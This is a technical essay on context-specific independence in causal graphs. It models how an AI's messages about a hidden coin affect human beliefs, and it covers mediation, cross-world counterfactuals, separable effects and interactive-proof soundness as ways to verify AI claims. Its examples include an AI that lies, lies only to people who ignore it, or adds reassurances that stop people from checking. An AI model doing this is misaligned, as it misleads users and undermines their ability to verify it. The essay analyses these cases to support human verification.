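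Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, relax the restriction. Their method allows context variables to have causes, provided that researchers observe them, and it allows any number of values. In tests on random graphs with up to 50 variables and a limit of five minutes per run, it found about as many identifiable effects as the program from Tikka and colleagues, which ran out of time on most graphs with 15 or more variables. However, their proof that the method is complete covers only problems without context-specific independencies.

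They also show that identifying an effect can depend on knowing all of a variable's possible values. In their flight delay example, the effect is identifiable only if the researcher knows that every flight is either short or long. The formula for messages requires the same kind of knowledge, because a third type of user who fits neither description would leave part of the sum unknown.

### Learning the contexts from data

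These methods take the labels as given, and Chen and Darwiche leave open whether the labels come from expert knowledge or from data. Mokhtarian and colleagues also propose a way to learn them when the causal graph is known. For each arrow between two observed variables and each setting of the control variables, their procedure tests whether the two ends are independent given their observed ancestors. If they are, it marks the arrow as vacuous for that setting. If the observed distribution is known exactly, the procedure finds every vacuous arrow whose two ends could be separated in the graph by some set of observed variables once the arrow is removed.

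Neither of the labels in the tailored-message example can be learned this way. The arrow from leaning to message starts at a hidden variable, so we cannot test for independence there. The hidden leaning would also still connect message and belief if the arrow between them were deleted, so the regulars' data show a strong dependence, 0.82 against 0.18, even though the message does not influence them.

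If the claim is the functional one, the procedure makes the opposite mistake with the divided audience. When the topic is charged, it finds no dependence and marks the arrow as vacuous. This label is harmless for predicting how the whole audience would respond to an intervention, since the distribution of beliefs would stay the same, but it is wrong about every individual.

With real data, a test within one context may have too small a sample, because it can use only the cases from that context. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a study fall into the context of interest, 50 of them received each message, and about half of each group believe 1. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the message then extends roughly 20 percentage points either side of the observed difference, so the study could easily miss an effect of 15 points. Missing a real dependence is especially harmful in causal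 discovery, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, because it can remove a true arrow early on and distort the later steps. An upper limit on the size of the effect therefore supports a claim of no influence more convincingly than a test that merely failed to detect an effect.

Selecting cases by context can also create a dependence. Suppose half the messages are alarming, half the people are anxious, and the two are unrelated. A person asks a follow-up question if the message is alarming or the person is anxious. Among those who ask, everyone who received a calm message is anxious, compared with half of those who received an alarming one. If anxious people already held different beliefs, beliefs will vary with the message in this group even if the message has no influence. Günther and colleagues describe the same bias in climate data, where looking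 only at dry soil creates a spurious link between rainfall and heat flow. Their algorithm reduces the bias by using the full data set for each test unless it has to restrict the data to one context, but the user must still supply the context variable.

Rabel and Runge (2025), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, drop that requirement. They look for arrows that appear and disappear within a data set when nobody has recorded the context. Their method tests pairs of variables directly, and each test has three possible results: independent, dependent, or dependent in only some parts of the data. They argue that the more obvious approach, dividing the data into periods or regions and then learning a graph for each, works badly on large data sets because errors in the division carry over into the graphs. That approach also has to deal with many combinations, since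 ten arrows that switch on and off independently can produce 2^10 = 1,024 different graphs.

If the records of an AI system's conversations were in chronological order, a method like this might detect a period in which messages stopped affecting beliefs. The contexts would need to form some pattern, such as long stretches of time. Rabel and Runge note that data cannot show in full generality whether such a structure exists, so the researcher has to assume something about its form. Their experiments used continuous variables, linear relationships and no hidden common causes, conditions very different from those in which people read messages tailored to their leanings. If trusting and contrarian people appear in random order, with one belief recorded per person, the records have the same distribution as those of an audience that guesses, so no method could find the two groups from those records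 alone.

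## How does a context divide one arrow into several paths?

A label on the arrow from message to belief shows when the arrow is vacuous, but it does not split the arrow into separate paths. Boutilier and colleagues also describe a way to redraw the graph so that each value of a gate has its own path. They designed it to speed up calculations in large networks, but it can also show how much of a message's effect arises in each context.

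### Splitting a variable by one of its parents

Take a variable X that has a true-or-false parent A and some other parents. The construction has three steps:

1. Create a variable for the value X would take if A were true. Its parents are the other parents of X, and its table consists of the rows of X's table in which A is true.
2. Create a second variable in the same way for the value X would take if A were false.
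3. Turn X into a selector, or multiplexer, which copies the first new variable when A is true and the second when A is false.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that this achieves little for a typical variable, because the two new tables together are as large as the old one. The saving comes from context-specific independence. In their example, X has four parents besides A, two of which matter only when A is true and two only when A is false. The original table has 32 entries. After the split, each new variable has two parents and a table of four entries. The selector's table has eight entries, but its rule fixes them all, so we only need to estimate the eight probabilities in the two new tables.

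In the running example, the gate C (whether the human looks the coin up) splits the belief B into two variables. B₀ is the belief if unchecked, meaning what the human would believe without looking, and B₁ is the belief if checked. In general, the message and the coin would each have an arrow to both. Here the labels remove the arrow from M to B₁ and the arrow from W to B₀. This leaves

M → B₀ → B ← B₁ ← W,

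with a further arrow from C to B. The message keeps its path through the belief if unchecked and loses its path through the belief if checked.

Boutilier and colleagues repeat the split wherever a new variable's table has more structure. A human who does not look adopts the message with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses. If the graph included this choice between adopting and guessing as a parent of B₀, then after a second split the message's only path would run through the belief of a human who neither looks nor guesses. That context occurs with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and in it the message fully determines the belief.

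The redrawn graph doesn't show the contexts. The path from M through B₀ to B is still there when C = 1, even though the message then has no effect. The selector's rule contains that information, and Boutilier and colleagues note that none of the context-specific independencies can be read from the new graph alone.

The construction works for any variable and any parent, so being able to split an arrow does not show that the resulting paths differ. If a modeller added the day of the week as a parent of the belief, although it makes no difference, the message would have one path through the belief on weekdays and another at weekends, with identical tables. A split is informative only if its contexts correspond to a difference that someone cares about. The gate C distinguishes cases where the message has influence from cases where it has none, but it does not distinguish informative influence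 from misleading influence.

### How much of the effect arises in each context

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates Judea Pearl's definition of an effect along chosen paths. The cause takes its new value only along those paths and keeps its default value everywhere else.

Suppose the message changes from its default, 0, to 1 only along the path through B₀. If the human has looked, the selector copies B₁ and the belief stays the same. If the human has not looked, the belief changes from what it would be after message 0 to what it would be after message 1. The average change over everyone is therefore the average change among people who did not look, multiplied by their share of the population.

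The same argument works for any context c, as long as the message does not affect the gate. Because the gate is also independent of the coin in this example, the context-restricted effect at a given value w of the coin is

P(C = c) × [P(B = 1 | do(M = 1), W = w, C = c) − P(B = 1 | do(M = 0), W = w, C = c)].

Suppose the coin shows 0, so that message 1 is false:

| Context | Share | P(B = 1) after message 1 | P(B = 1) after message 0 | Context-restricted effect |
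|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Checked | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across both contexts, the probability of believing 1 is 0.63 after message 1 and 0.07 after message 0. The total effect is 0.63 − 0.07 = 0.56, and all of it comes from the unchecked context.

An experimenter can measure this by randomising the messages and sorting people by context. Out of 1,000 people, 500 receive each message, and about 350 in each group do not look. Among those who do not look, about 315 of the people who received message 1 believe 1, compared with about 35 of those who received message 0. The difference is 280 people out of the 500 in each group, or 0.56. The method works even if people who look are more sceptical by temperament than people who don't, because each comparison stays within one context.

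The experimenter also needs to know that the message does not affect the gate. If the share of people who look differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the message affects the gate. Equal shares are weaker evidence that it does not, since the message could prompt some people to look and discourage an equal number from looking.

When the coin shows 1, the total effect of message 1 is 0.93 − 0.37 = 0.56, again through B₀. Message 1 now informs 56% of people through the same path by which it misled 56% in the earlier case.

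### When the message talks people out of checking

Now suppose message 1 comes with a reassurance that there is no need to check, and the share who look falls from 30% to 10%. Message 0 has no reassurance, so 30% still look after it. If the coin shows 0, the probability of believing 1 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after message 1 and stays at 0.07 after message 0, so the total effect is now 0.74.

Sorting people by context no longer divides this effect correctly. Among those who do not look, the difference between the messages is still 0.8, but their share is 0.7 after message 0 and 0.9 after message 1. Multiplying the difference by the share gives 0.56 or 0.72, and neither equals the total effect, even though people who look contribute nothing. The people being compared may also differ, because those who do not look after message 1 include some whom the reassurance deterred from looking. *Conditional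 separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a comparison is not in general a causal effect, even in a randomised trial, because it compares outcomes in different sets of people.

Isolating the path through B₀ would require holding each person's gate where message 0 would have left it while their belief responded to message 1. Let C(0) be whether a person would look after message 0, and let B(1, c) be what they would believe after message 1 if the gate were set to c. The quantity needed is B(1, C(0)). Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call this a cross-world counterfactual because it combines one person's responses to two treatments that the person cannot receive at the same time. "World" here means a hypothetical course of events, not the coin W. Giving a person one message and then the other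 would help only if the first had no lasting effect, which is unlikely when the outcome is a belief.

The usual solution is to assume cross-world independence. For each setting c of the gate, B(1, c) must be independent of C(0), so knowing whether someone would have looked after message 0 reveals nothing about how they would respond to message 1 with the gate fixed. With the coin at 0, the calculation is

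P(B(1, C(0)) = 1)
= Σ P(B(1, c) = 1 | C(0) = c) P(C(0) = c)
= Σ P(B(1, c) = 1) P(C(0) = c)
= Σ P(B = 1 | M = 1, C = c) P(C = c | M = 0)
= 0.9 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.63,

where each sum runs over the two values of c. The second step uses cross-world independence. The third requires randomised messages and no ordinary common cause of the gate and the belief. The result is Pearl's mediation formula, applied here to messages and checking.

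On this assumption, the path through B₀ accounts for 0.63 − 0.07 = 0.56 of the total effect, and the gate accounts for the other 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18. Changing the gate first and the claim second instead gives 0.02 for the gate and 0.72 for the path through B₀. The results differ because discouraging people from checking does much more damage when the claim they would have checked is false. Any figure for the gate's share must therefore be given with the order of the changes.

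### Why the assumption can fail without leaving a trace

In Pearl's structural models, cross-world independence follows from the graph here if the random terms for the gate and the belief are independent of each other. This is a strong condition that the data cannot confirm.

Suppose 30% of people are suspicious. After message 0, all the suspicious people look and nobody else does. After message 1, which includes a reassurance, a random 10% of everyone looks, but suspicion now affects belief. Among people who do not look, everyone who is not suspicious believes message 1, but only two-thirds of the suspicious do. The overall share of non-lookers who believe it is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. This and all the other observed figures are the same as before.

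Everyone who would not have looked after message 0 now believes message 1, so the mixed counterfactual has a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.63. The path through B₀ accounts for 63 percentage points of the total effect instead of 56, and the gate accounts for 11 instead of 18. An experimenter who randomised both the message and the opportunity to look would not detect this change, because 90% of people told 1 and prevented from looking would still believe it, as the original data suggest.

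Robins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the same structure. Participants in a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, receive the drug or a placebo at random and can visit a clinic that treats a side effect. People outside the trial choose whether to take the drug and have no such clinic. An unrecorded inclination to accept treatment affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who accepts the clinic's treatment inside it. It never affects both drug use and vision in the same context.

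These context-specific independencies identify the effect of the clinic on vision if everyone took the drug or if nobody did, but not if each person took it only when they would have chosen it outside the trial, because the inclination connects that choice with their use of the clinic. Labels can therefore rule out confounding within every context and still leave it between contexts.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a similar example with a gene that slows walking only before knee surgery and worsens scarring only after it. The paper also discusses a more familiar problem, which could arise with messages through trust. If message 1 makes people trust the AI more, and trust affects both checking and belief, then isolating one path requires each person's trust to be at two levels at once. In general, the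 data do not identify the effect even if researchers measure trust and all the random terms are independent.

The effect through B₀ can still be bounded without cross-world independence. 10% of people would not believe message 1 even if they could not look. These people could all be among the 70% who would not have looked after message 0, or all among the other 30%. The mixed counterfactual therefore has a probability between 0.60 and 0.70, and the effect through B₀ is between 53 and 63 percentage points. Robins and colleagues' formula for such bounds gives the same range, and the suspicious audience is at its upper end. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds where possible because they show how much a precise estimate depends on the assumption.

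Researchers could also find out beforehand who would check. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, study a marker, fixed before treatment, that reveals what each person's intermediate variable would be under a reference treatment. In the message example, the marker could be a habit of checking. People with the habit would always look after message 0, and people without it would never look after either message, so the reassurance could stop people from checking but never prompt them to check. If researchers could observe the habit, they could use it as the context instead of C, and the simple formula would apply again because the message cannot change an existing habit. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such conditions are plausible in most settings.

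Interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption by measuring a different quantity. The experimenter assigns checking by lottery, at the rate seen after message 0, instead of keeping each person's own gate. This also gives 0.63 for the suspicious audience, but the result describes a policy of random checking and no longer reflects which people would have checked.

### Dividing the message instead of the belief

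Robins and Richardson proposed a different approach in 2010, with an example about cigarettes. Pearl had justified his interest in mixed counterfactuals with stories about changing a treatment. In the cigarette version of such a story, a smoking trial has measured high blood pressure and heart attacks, and researchers want to predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes. They believe that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. The prediction therefore combines a smoker's exposure to the other toxins with the blood pressure of someone who has stopped smoking.

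That combination is a cross-world counterfactual if smoking is a single variable. If nicotine and the other ingredients are separate variables, it is the ordinary result of setting nicotine to 0 and the other ingredients to 1. Once nicotine-free cigarettes existed, researchers could test the prediction without intervening on anyone's blood pressure.

Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, call the effects of such components separable effects. Message 1 in the example has two components, a claim about the coin and a reassurance. An experiment could vary them independently. If the reassurance affects belief only through checking, the claim has no effect on checking, and nothing like suspicion links the two, the probabilities of believing 1 when the coin shows 0 are:

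| | No reassurance (30% look) | Reassurance (10% look) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the coin shows 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Claim that the coin shows 1 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The original messages are the top-left and bottom-right cells. Changing the claim first divides the difference between them into 0.56 + 0.18, and changing the reassurance first divides it into 0.02 + 0.72. These are the two divisions found earlier, but each number is now a difference between groups that an experimenter could observe. With the suspicious audience, the bottom-left cell would be 0.70, so this experiment would reveal the error that the earlier one did not reveal.

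Separating the claim from the reassurance also makes sorting by context valid again. Stensrud and colleagues' conditional separable effects compare people with the same status after treatment, which requires that the component under study not affect that status. If the claim alone changes nobody's decision to look, the same people would not look whichever claim they received. Without the reassurance, the claim changes these people's probability of believing 1 by 0.8, and multiplying by their share of 0.7 gives the context-restricted effect of 0.56. The experiment can test the condition by holding the reassurance fixed and comparing how many people look after each claim. The condition may well fail, since a surprising claim can make people look by itself.

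Stensrud and colleagues also suggest adding groups that receive the original treatments, to test whether the components together reproduce them. In the message experiment, these groups would show whether separating the reassurance from the claim had changed the message's effect. The components need not be physical parts of the original, according to *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020). A rewritten message would be enough if it affected belief and checking in the required way.

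Whether a split makes sense depends on knowledge of the mechanism. Stensrud and colleagues (2019) consider an oestrogen treatment that lowers deaths from prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone but is thought to raise deaths from heart disease through blood clotting. The split is plausible because other treatments suppress testosterone without the added heart risk. Statins are harder to divide because they appear to reduce both dementia and deaths by lowering cholesterol. To separate these effects, Stensrud and colleagues have to imagine a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain.

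The reassurance resembles the oestrogen case, and removing it would help. When the coin shows 0, the share of people misled by the claim that it shows 1 would fall from 81% to 63%. When the coin shows 1, the share who correctly believe the claim would rise from 91% to 93%, because more people would check. The claim itself is more like a statin, since it both informs and misleads through people who have not looked. No part of its wording produces only one of these effects, so a context that separates them would have to involve the coin as well as the message.

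## Can the truth of the message serve as the context?

The most direct way to include the coin is to split the arrow M → B into two channels, one for true messages and one for false ones. A designer could then look for a situation in which only the channel for true messages is active. As in the original graph W → M → B, the human can learn about the coin only from the AI.

### The coin as the context

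One version of this idea uses the value of W as the context. When the coin shows 0, the claim that it shows 1 is false. If the arrow from message to belief were vacuous at W = 0 but not at W = 1, that claim could still inform people but could not mislead them.

The human's structural function makes this impossible. Write it as B = f(M, U), where U is the random term that decides whether the human adopts the message and how any guess turns out. U is independent of the coin, so

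P(B = b | do(M = m), W = w) = P(f(m, U) = b | W = w)
= P(f(m, U) = b).

The last expression does not contain w, so if messages 0 and 1 lead to the same distribution of beliefs when the coin shows 0, they also do when it shows 1. The arrow is therefore vacuous for both values of the coin or for neither. In the running example, it is vacuous for neither.

The same is true of the functional claim. If no individual would respond to a change of message when the coin shows 0, then f(0, u) = f(1, u) for every value u of the random term, and the coin does not appear in this equation either.

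The proof does not depend on the coin example. A context can switch off an arrow only if it is an input to the structural function of the variable the arrow points to. The air conditioner's switch is an input to the function for indoor temperature, and the gate C is an input to the function for the belief of a human who can look the coin up.

Boutilier and colleagues build this principle into their definition of a vacuous arrow, which uses only the part of the context that concerns the child's parents. Since W is not a parent of B, adding "W = 0" to the context doesn't change whether the arrow is vacuous. Rabel and colleagues' result about physical graphs has the same basis, because fixing a context variable changes only its own function and any function that takes it as an input.

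### The same result for observed data

The two-line proof assumes that the message is set from outside. Mokhtarian and colleagues prove a counterpart for ordinary probabilities in *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables*. Their Lemma 1 concerns an arrow from Y to X that is vacuous for one setting of the control variables, which are observed variables without parents. If none of these is a parent of X, then X is independent of Y given the other parents of X, and the arrow can be deleted from the graph altogether.

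Applied to M → B, with W as the only control variable, the proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the arrow is vacuous when W = w. The coin has no parents, so observing its value tells us the same about the other variables as setting it. With W set to w and the vacuous arrow deleted, nothing connects M and B, so P(B | M = 0, W = w) = P(B | M = 1, W = w).
2. The coin affects the belief only through the message, so it adds no information about the belief once the message is known. We can therefore drop W from both sides, which gives P(B | M = 0) = P(B | M = 1).

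In the running example, the second equation's probabilities of believing 1 are 0.1 and 0.9, so the equation is false. The arrow therefore cannot be vacuous for either value of the coin.

The lemma assumes that every variable has finitely many values, that the graph has no cycles and that the random terms are independent of one another. The researchers must observe the control variables, but the human need not. A coin that the human cannot see therefore qualifies if someone records the toss. The proof also compares both messages at the same value of the coin, which again excludes an AI that always tells the truth or always lies.

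Combining the coin with a circumstance that does affect the human's response leaves the coin irrelevant to whether the arrow is vacuous. Suppose the human ignores the AI when tired, and tiredness has no causes in the model. The arrow is then vacuous for a tired human whether the coin shows 0 or 1. Mokhtarian and colleagues prove in general that only the control variables that are parents of the belief affect whether the arrow is vacuous.

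### Sorting messages by truth

Another version of the idea uses the relation between message and coin. Let the truth indicator T be 1 if M = W and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI is honest three times in four, regardless of the coin and of who receives the message. With 800 people, the expected results are:

| Context | Coin | Message | People | Number who believe 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
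| True message (T = 1) | 0 | 0 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| True message (T = 1) | 1 | 1 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| False message (T = 0) | 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| False message (T = 0) | 0 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Beliefs vary with the message as much when it is false as when it is true, so the arrow from message to belief is present in both contexts. The message and the coin together determine T, and the coin gives no information about the belief once the message is known, so P(B | M, T) = P(B | M).

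Fixing the coin as well as T produces an independence, but a trivial one. If the coin shows 1, a true message must be 1 and a false message must be 0. Only one message is possible in either case, which is the most extreme form of the observational-support problem. The independence would hold for lies as well as truths, and even for a human who believed every message.

T also differs from the gate C because the message affects it. Günther and colleagues call such a context endogenous, meaning that other variables in the system influence it. In the earlier example, a reassurance moved some people from the checked context to the unchecked one. Changing the message while the coin stays the same always changes T, so it moves everyone to the other context. Changing the message alone can't turn a true 0 into a true 1, because the coin would have to change too.

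Selecting cases by T also creates the kind of bias seen earlier with follow-up questions. Suppose the AI knows nothing about the coin and picks its messages at random. Half of the messages will be true, and 90% of the people who receive those will hold true beliefs, compared with 10% of the people who receive false ones. Overall, the messages contain no information about the coin. Beliefs track the coin among the true messages only because selecting by T picks out the cases in which the message happens to match the coin.

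Sorting by truth can appear to work if the AI's honesty depends on who is listening. For example, the AI might be able to identify the 20% of people who ignore it and guess, and lie only to them. Half of the people who receive false messages would then believe 1 whichever message they get, while everyone who receives a true message would believe it, so the arrow would look vacuous for false messages and live for true ones.

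However, the context that matters is whether the person ignores the AI, which is part of the human's structural function. If the AI lied to the receptive people and told the truth to those who ignore it, the pattern would reverse even though the people are the same. The earlier equation P(B | M, T) = P(B | M) fails in both cases because the AI's choice of message depends on U.

### Accuracy instead of belief

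A third version replaces the belief with its accuracy, which is 1 if B = W and 0 otherwise. The coin is an input to accuracy by definition, so the argument against using W as the context no longer applies. In the running example, the probabilities of a true belief are:

| Coin | After message 0 | After message 1 | Effect of sending 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |

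The message affects accuracy at both values of the coin, so the arrow from message to accuracy is not vacuous at either value. For a fair coin, the average effect is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. An experimenter who assigned messages at random and recorded only the message and whether the belief was true would find 50% accuracy after either message. Message and accuracy would be independent overall but dependent at each value of the coin, which is the opposite of context-specific independence.

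The average effect is zero only if the coin is fair. If the coin showed 1 in 70% of tosses, the average effect would be 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32. Message 1 would then be true more often, but it would not be more trustworthy in itself.

The message and the coin interact in the statistical sense, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Context-specific independence describes only interactions in which an effect disappears at some values, so it cannot describe this one, where the effect reverses sign but keeps its full size.

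Accuracy is 0.9 whenever M = W and 0.1 otherwise, so the rows of its table can be grouped by whether the message is true. Boutilier and colleagues allow such conditions, which they call generalized propositions, as the most general way to group rows that have the same probabilities. But as Pensar and colleagues point out, an arbitrary grouping can go beyond context-specific independence. A label on the arrow from the message would require two rows with the same coin and different messages to have equal probabilities. The condition M = W instead groups the row for coin 0 and message 0 with the row for coin 1 and message 1, which differ in both respects, so it shortens the table without making any arrow vacuous.

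### Recording the direction of an influence

Qualitative probabilistic networks record the direction of an influence by replacing the numbers in a Bayesian network with signs. An arrow has the sign + if a higher value of the parent makes a higher value of the child more likely, and − if it makes a higher value of the child less likely. *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, by Renooij, Parsons and van der Gaag, extends these networks to express influences that hold only in particular contexts, which the basic version cannot do.

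In *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (2012), an influence can have the sign +, − or 0 in a given context, and 0 corresponds to context-specific independence. The arrow from message to accuracy would have the sign + when the coin shows 1 and − when the coin shows 0. A label can represent only the sign 0, which this arrow would never have.

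If the coin's value is unknown, the arrow has no fixed sign. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) calls such an influence non-monotonic and adds a "situational sign" for its direction given what is currently known. For a fair coin and randomly assigned messages, the situational sign would be zero. It would become positive for someone who learned that the coin shows 1. The human in the example can learn this only from the message whose truth is in question.

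Even when the coin is known, the signs of the effects do not separate informing from misleading. At W = 1, the effect of +0.8 compares a true message with a false one. Compared with silence, the true message informs and the false one misleads, so the context W = 1 contains both kinds of influence, as does W = 0.

Describing the AI's choice as "tell the truth" or "lie" instead of "say 1" or "say 0" removes the reversal. Telling the truth instead of lying raises accuracy by 0.8 whatever the coin shows, so there is still no context in which the effect vanishes. This description also suits only an AI that knows how the coin landed, because otherwise it cannot choose whether to say something true.

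### What an arrow from the coin to the belief would mean

Adding the missing arrow from W to B would make the coin an input to the human's function, so the coin could appear in a label. But adding the arrow would also mean claiming, as a fact about the human, that changing the coin could change the belief even with the message held fixed.

This claim is false for the human in the running example. If someone turned the coin over out of sight after the AI had sent its message, the human's belief would stay the same. An experimenter could test the claim by assigning messages to 1,000 people at random, without regard to the coin. About 250 people would receive message 1 when the coin shows 1, and about 250 would receive it when the coin shows 0. If people have no other access to the coin, about 225 in each group will believe the coin shows 1. A clear difference between the groups would be evidence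 that people get some information about the coin by another route.

Without such evidence, the added arrow from the coin to B would be vacuous, because the new table for B would repeat the old rows for each value of the coin.

Even a human who does have access to the coin may not produce the label a designer wants. Consider an ideal listener who treats true messages as before but ignores every false one and guesses instead. The probabilities of believing 1 are:

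| Coin | After message 0 | After message 1 | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

True messages inform this listener, and false ones have no more effect than silence. The arrow M → B is still not vacuous at either value of the coin, because the two messages have different effects in each row. Any listener who benefits from true messages and disregards false ones must respond differently to them. A label that made the arrow vacuous at some value of the coin would remove the informative influence there along with the misleading one.

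The partial conditional independence introduced earlier describes the ideal listener, with silence counted as a third message. For this listener, a false message has the same effect as silence, whether it is message 1 when the coin shows 0 or message 0 when the coin shows 1. A designer who wants to know whether false messages mislead people should therefore compare them with silence, since comparing them with true messages mixes informative and misleading influence.

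### How much the human would have to know

Suppose a human's belief is f(M, U), where U is independent of the coin. If the arrow M → B is vacuous at one value of the coin, it is vacuous at every value. This holds for any function f, however sceptical, and for any number of messages and possible states of the world. Using the truth of the message as the context also fails if U is jointly independent of the coin and the message, and each message can be either true or false.

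The independence of U matters as much as the missing arrow from W to B. If people had hunches that tracked the coin, those hunches would be part of U, and the second line of the proof would no longer follow from the first. The same goes for any other variable that responds to the coin and affects the belief. For example, if a friend had seen the coin and could not hide a reaction, the coin could influence the human's belief through the friend's face.

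The result also allows a human to reject some falsehoods by their content. Suppose the AI can send a third message, "the coin landed on its edge", although the coin always shows 0 or 1. The human can ignore this message without seeing the coin, because it is false in every possible state. Rabel and Runge note that one can define a context for any range of an input's values over which a function is constant. Such a context could cover the edge message and silence, but it could not separate a true 1 from a false 1, because the message has the same value in both cases.

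Slight access to the coin gives only slight separation. Suppose that, for either message, changing the coin alters the probability of believing 1 by at most ε. Write P(m, w) for the probability of believing 1 after message m when the coin shows w. The effect of the message at W = 1 minus its effect at W = 0 is

[P(1, 1) − P(0, 1)] − [P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)]
= [P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)] − [P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)].

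Each bracket in the second line lies between −ε and ε, so the two effects can differ by at most 2ε. If the message has no effect at W = 0 and an effect of 0.8 at W = 1, ε must be at least 0.4. A human who guessed when the coin showed 0 but followed the message 80% of the time when it showed 1 would have an ε of exactly 0.4. For a human who learns about the coin only from the AI, ε is 0.

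## Can checking by the human make truth the context?

Truth can be a context only if the human has some access to the fact. Looking the fact up gives the human full access, but it makes true and false messages equally irrelevant, as the gate C does.

Checking an argument is different if the human could not have found it alone. Suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97. Few people would find these factors quickly, but anyone can multiply them and confirm the claim. If the AI made the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, no pair of factors would pass the check. A human who accepts such claims only when the multiplication works can be persuaded of true ones but not false ones.

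| What the human does | Effect of the message if the claim is true | Effect if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the AI's word | Informs | Misleads |
| Looks the fact up | None | None |
| Checks the AI's argument | Informs | None |

Here the claim is fixed, and the messages are different arguments for it. Changing the message therefore can't change whether the claim is true, whereas changing it always changed the truth indicator T. Fixing the claim also solves the problem with the ideal listener, whose arrow stayed active at both values of the coin because the AI could argue for either side. An argument that the number is prime would need its own check, and the graph would need a separate variable for whether the human accepts that argument.

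### From soundness to independence

Theoretical computer scientists study this arrangement as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Under the standard definition, given in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a protocol is δ-sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

The definition doesn't mention independence but implies an approximate form of it. Let A be 1 if the human accepts the claim and 0 if not. When the claim is false, P(A = 1 | do(M = m)) lies between 0 and δ for every message m. Two numbers in that range differ by at most δ, so for any messages m and m′,

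|P(A = 1 | do(M = m), claim false) − P(A = 1 | do(M = m′), claim false)| ≤ δ.

If δ is 0, the message has no effect in the context "claim false", and the independence is exact, as the definition from Boutilier and colleagues requires. If δ is small but positive, the message has almost no effect in that context, and the independence is only approximate.

A check that rejects every claim is sound, so a useful check must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can usually convince the verifier of a true claim. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ.

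Together, these conditions ensure that the message still affects the human's acceptance when the claim is true. A human who cannot settle the question alone learns nothing about the claim from silence, so they accept an unsupported claim equally often whether it is true or false. Soundness limits that probability to δ. A good argument for a true claim therefore raises the probability of acceptance by at least 1 − γ − δ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the message changes the probability of acceptance by at least 0.89 when the claim is true and by at most 0.01 when it is false.

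The converse fails. Someone who accepts every claim responds identically to all messages when the claim is false, so the independence is exact, yet this person believes every false claim. Independence limits how much the probability of acceptance varies between messages, not how high it is. Soundness also requires that the human rarely accept a false claim without support. If the probability of that is at most α, and changing the message changes the probability of accepting a false claim by at most δ, then no message can get a false claim accepted with probability above α + δ.

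Some protocols offer a weaker guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* distinguishes statistical soundness, which holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time (roughly, those with realistic resources). Under computational soundness, a convincing argument for a false claim may exist but be too hard for these provers to find. The independence then covers only the messages they could produce.

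### Two balls and a colour-blind person

Many claims have no check as short as a multiplication, but a series of random questions can sometimes replace one. Suppose a person with red-green colour blindness holds two balls that look identical to them. An AI with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The person can test the claim as follows:

1. Show one ball to the camera, then put both behind their back.
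2. Toss a coin in secret to decide whether to show the same ball again or the other one.
3. Ask the AI whether the ball has changed.
4. Repeat this for 20 rounds and accept the claim only if every answer is right.

If the balls differ in colour, an AI that reports what the camera shows is right every time. If the balls are identical, the picture is the same whichever ball the person shows, so any answer has a 1/2 probability of being right. The probability of 20 right answers is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

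| How the AI answers | P(accept) if the colours differ | P(accept) if the balls are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what the camera shows | 1 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Guesses | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Always says "changed" | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |

The AI's rule for answering matters a great deal if the balls are different, but not at all if they are identical. The person still cannot see the colours and would learn nothing without the AI.

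This is consistent with the earlier proof that a fact the human cannot observe never makes the arrow from message to belief vacuous at just one of the fact's values. If someone fixed the AI's 20 answers in advance, they would match the secret coin tosses with probability one in a million whether or not the colours differed, so the arrow from answers to belief is vacuous in both cases. Truth is a context only for the AI's rule, because the AI answers after the camera has recorded the balls, and the colours therefore help determine its answers.

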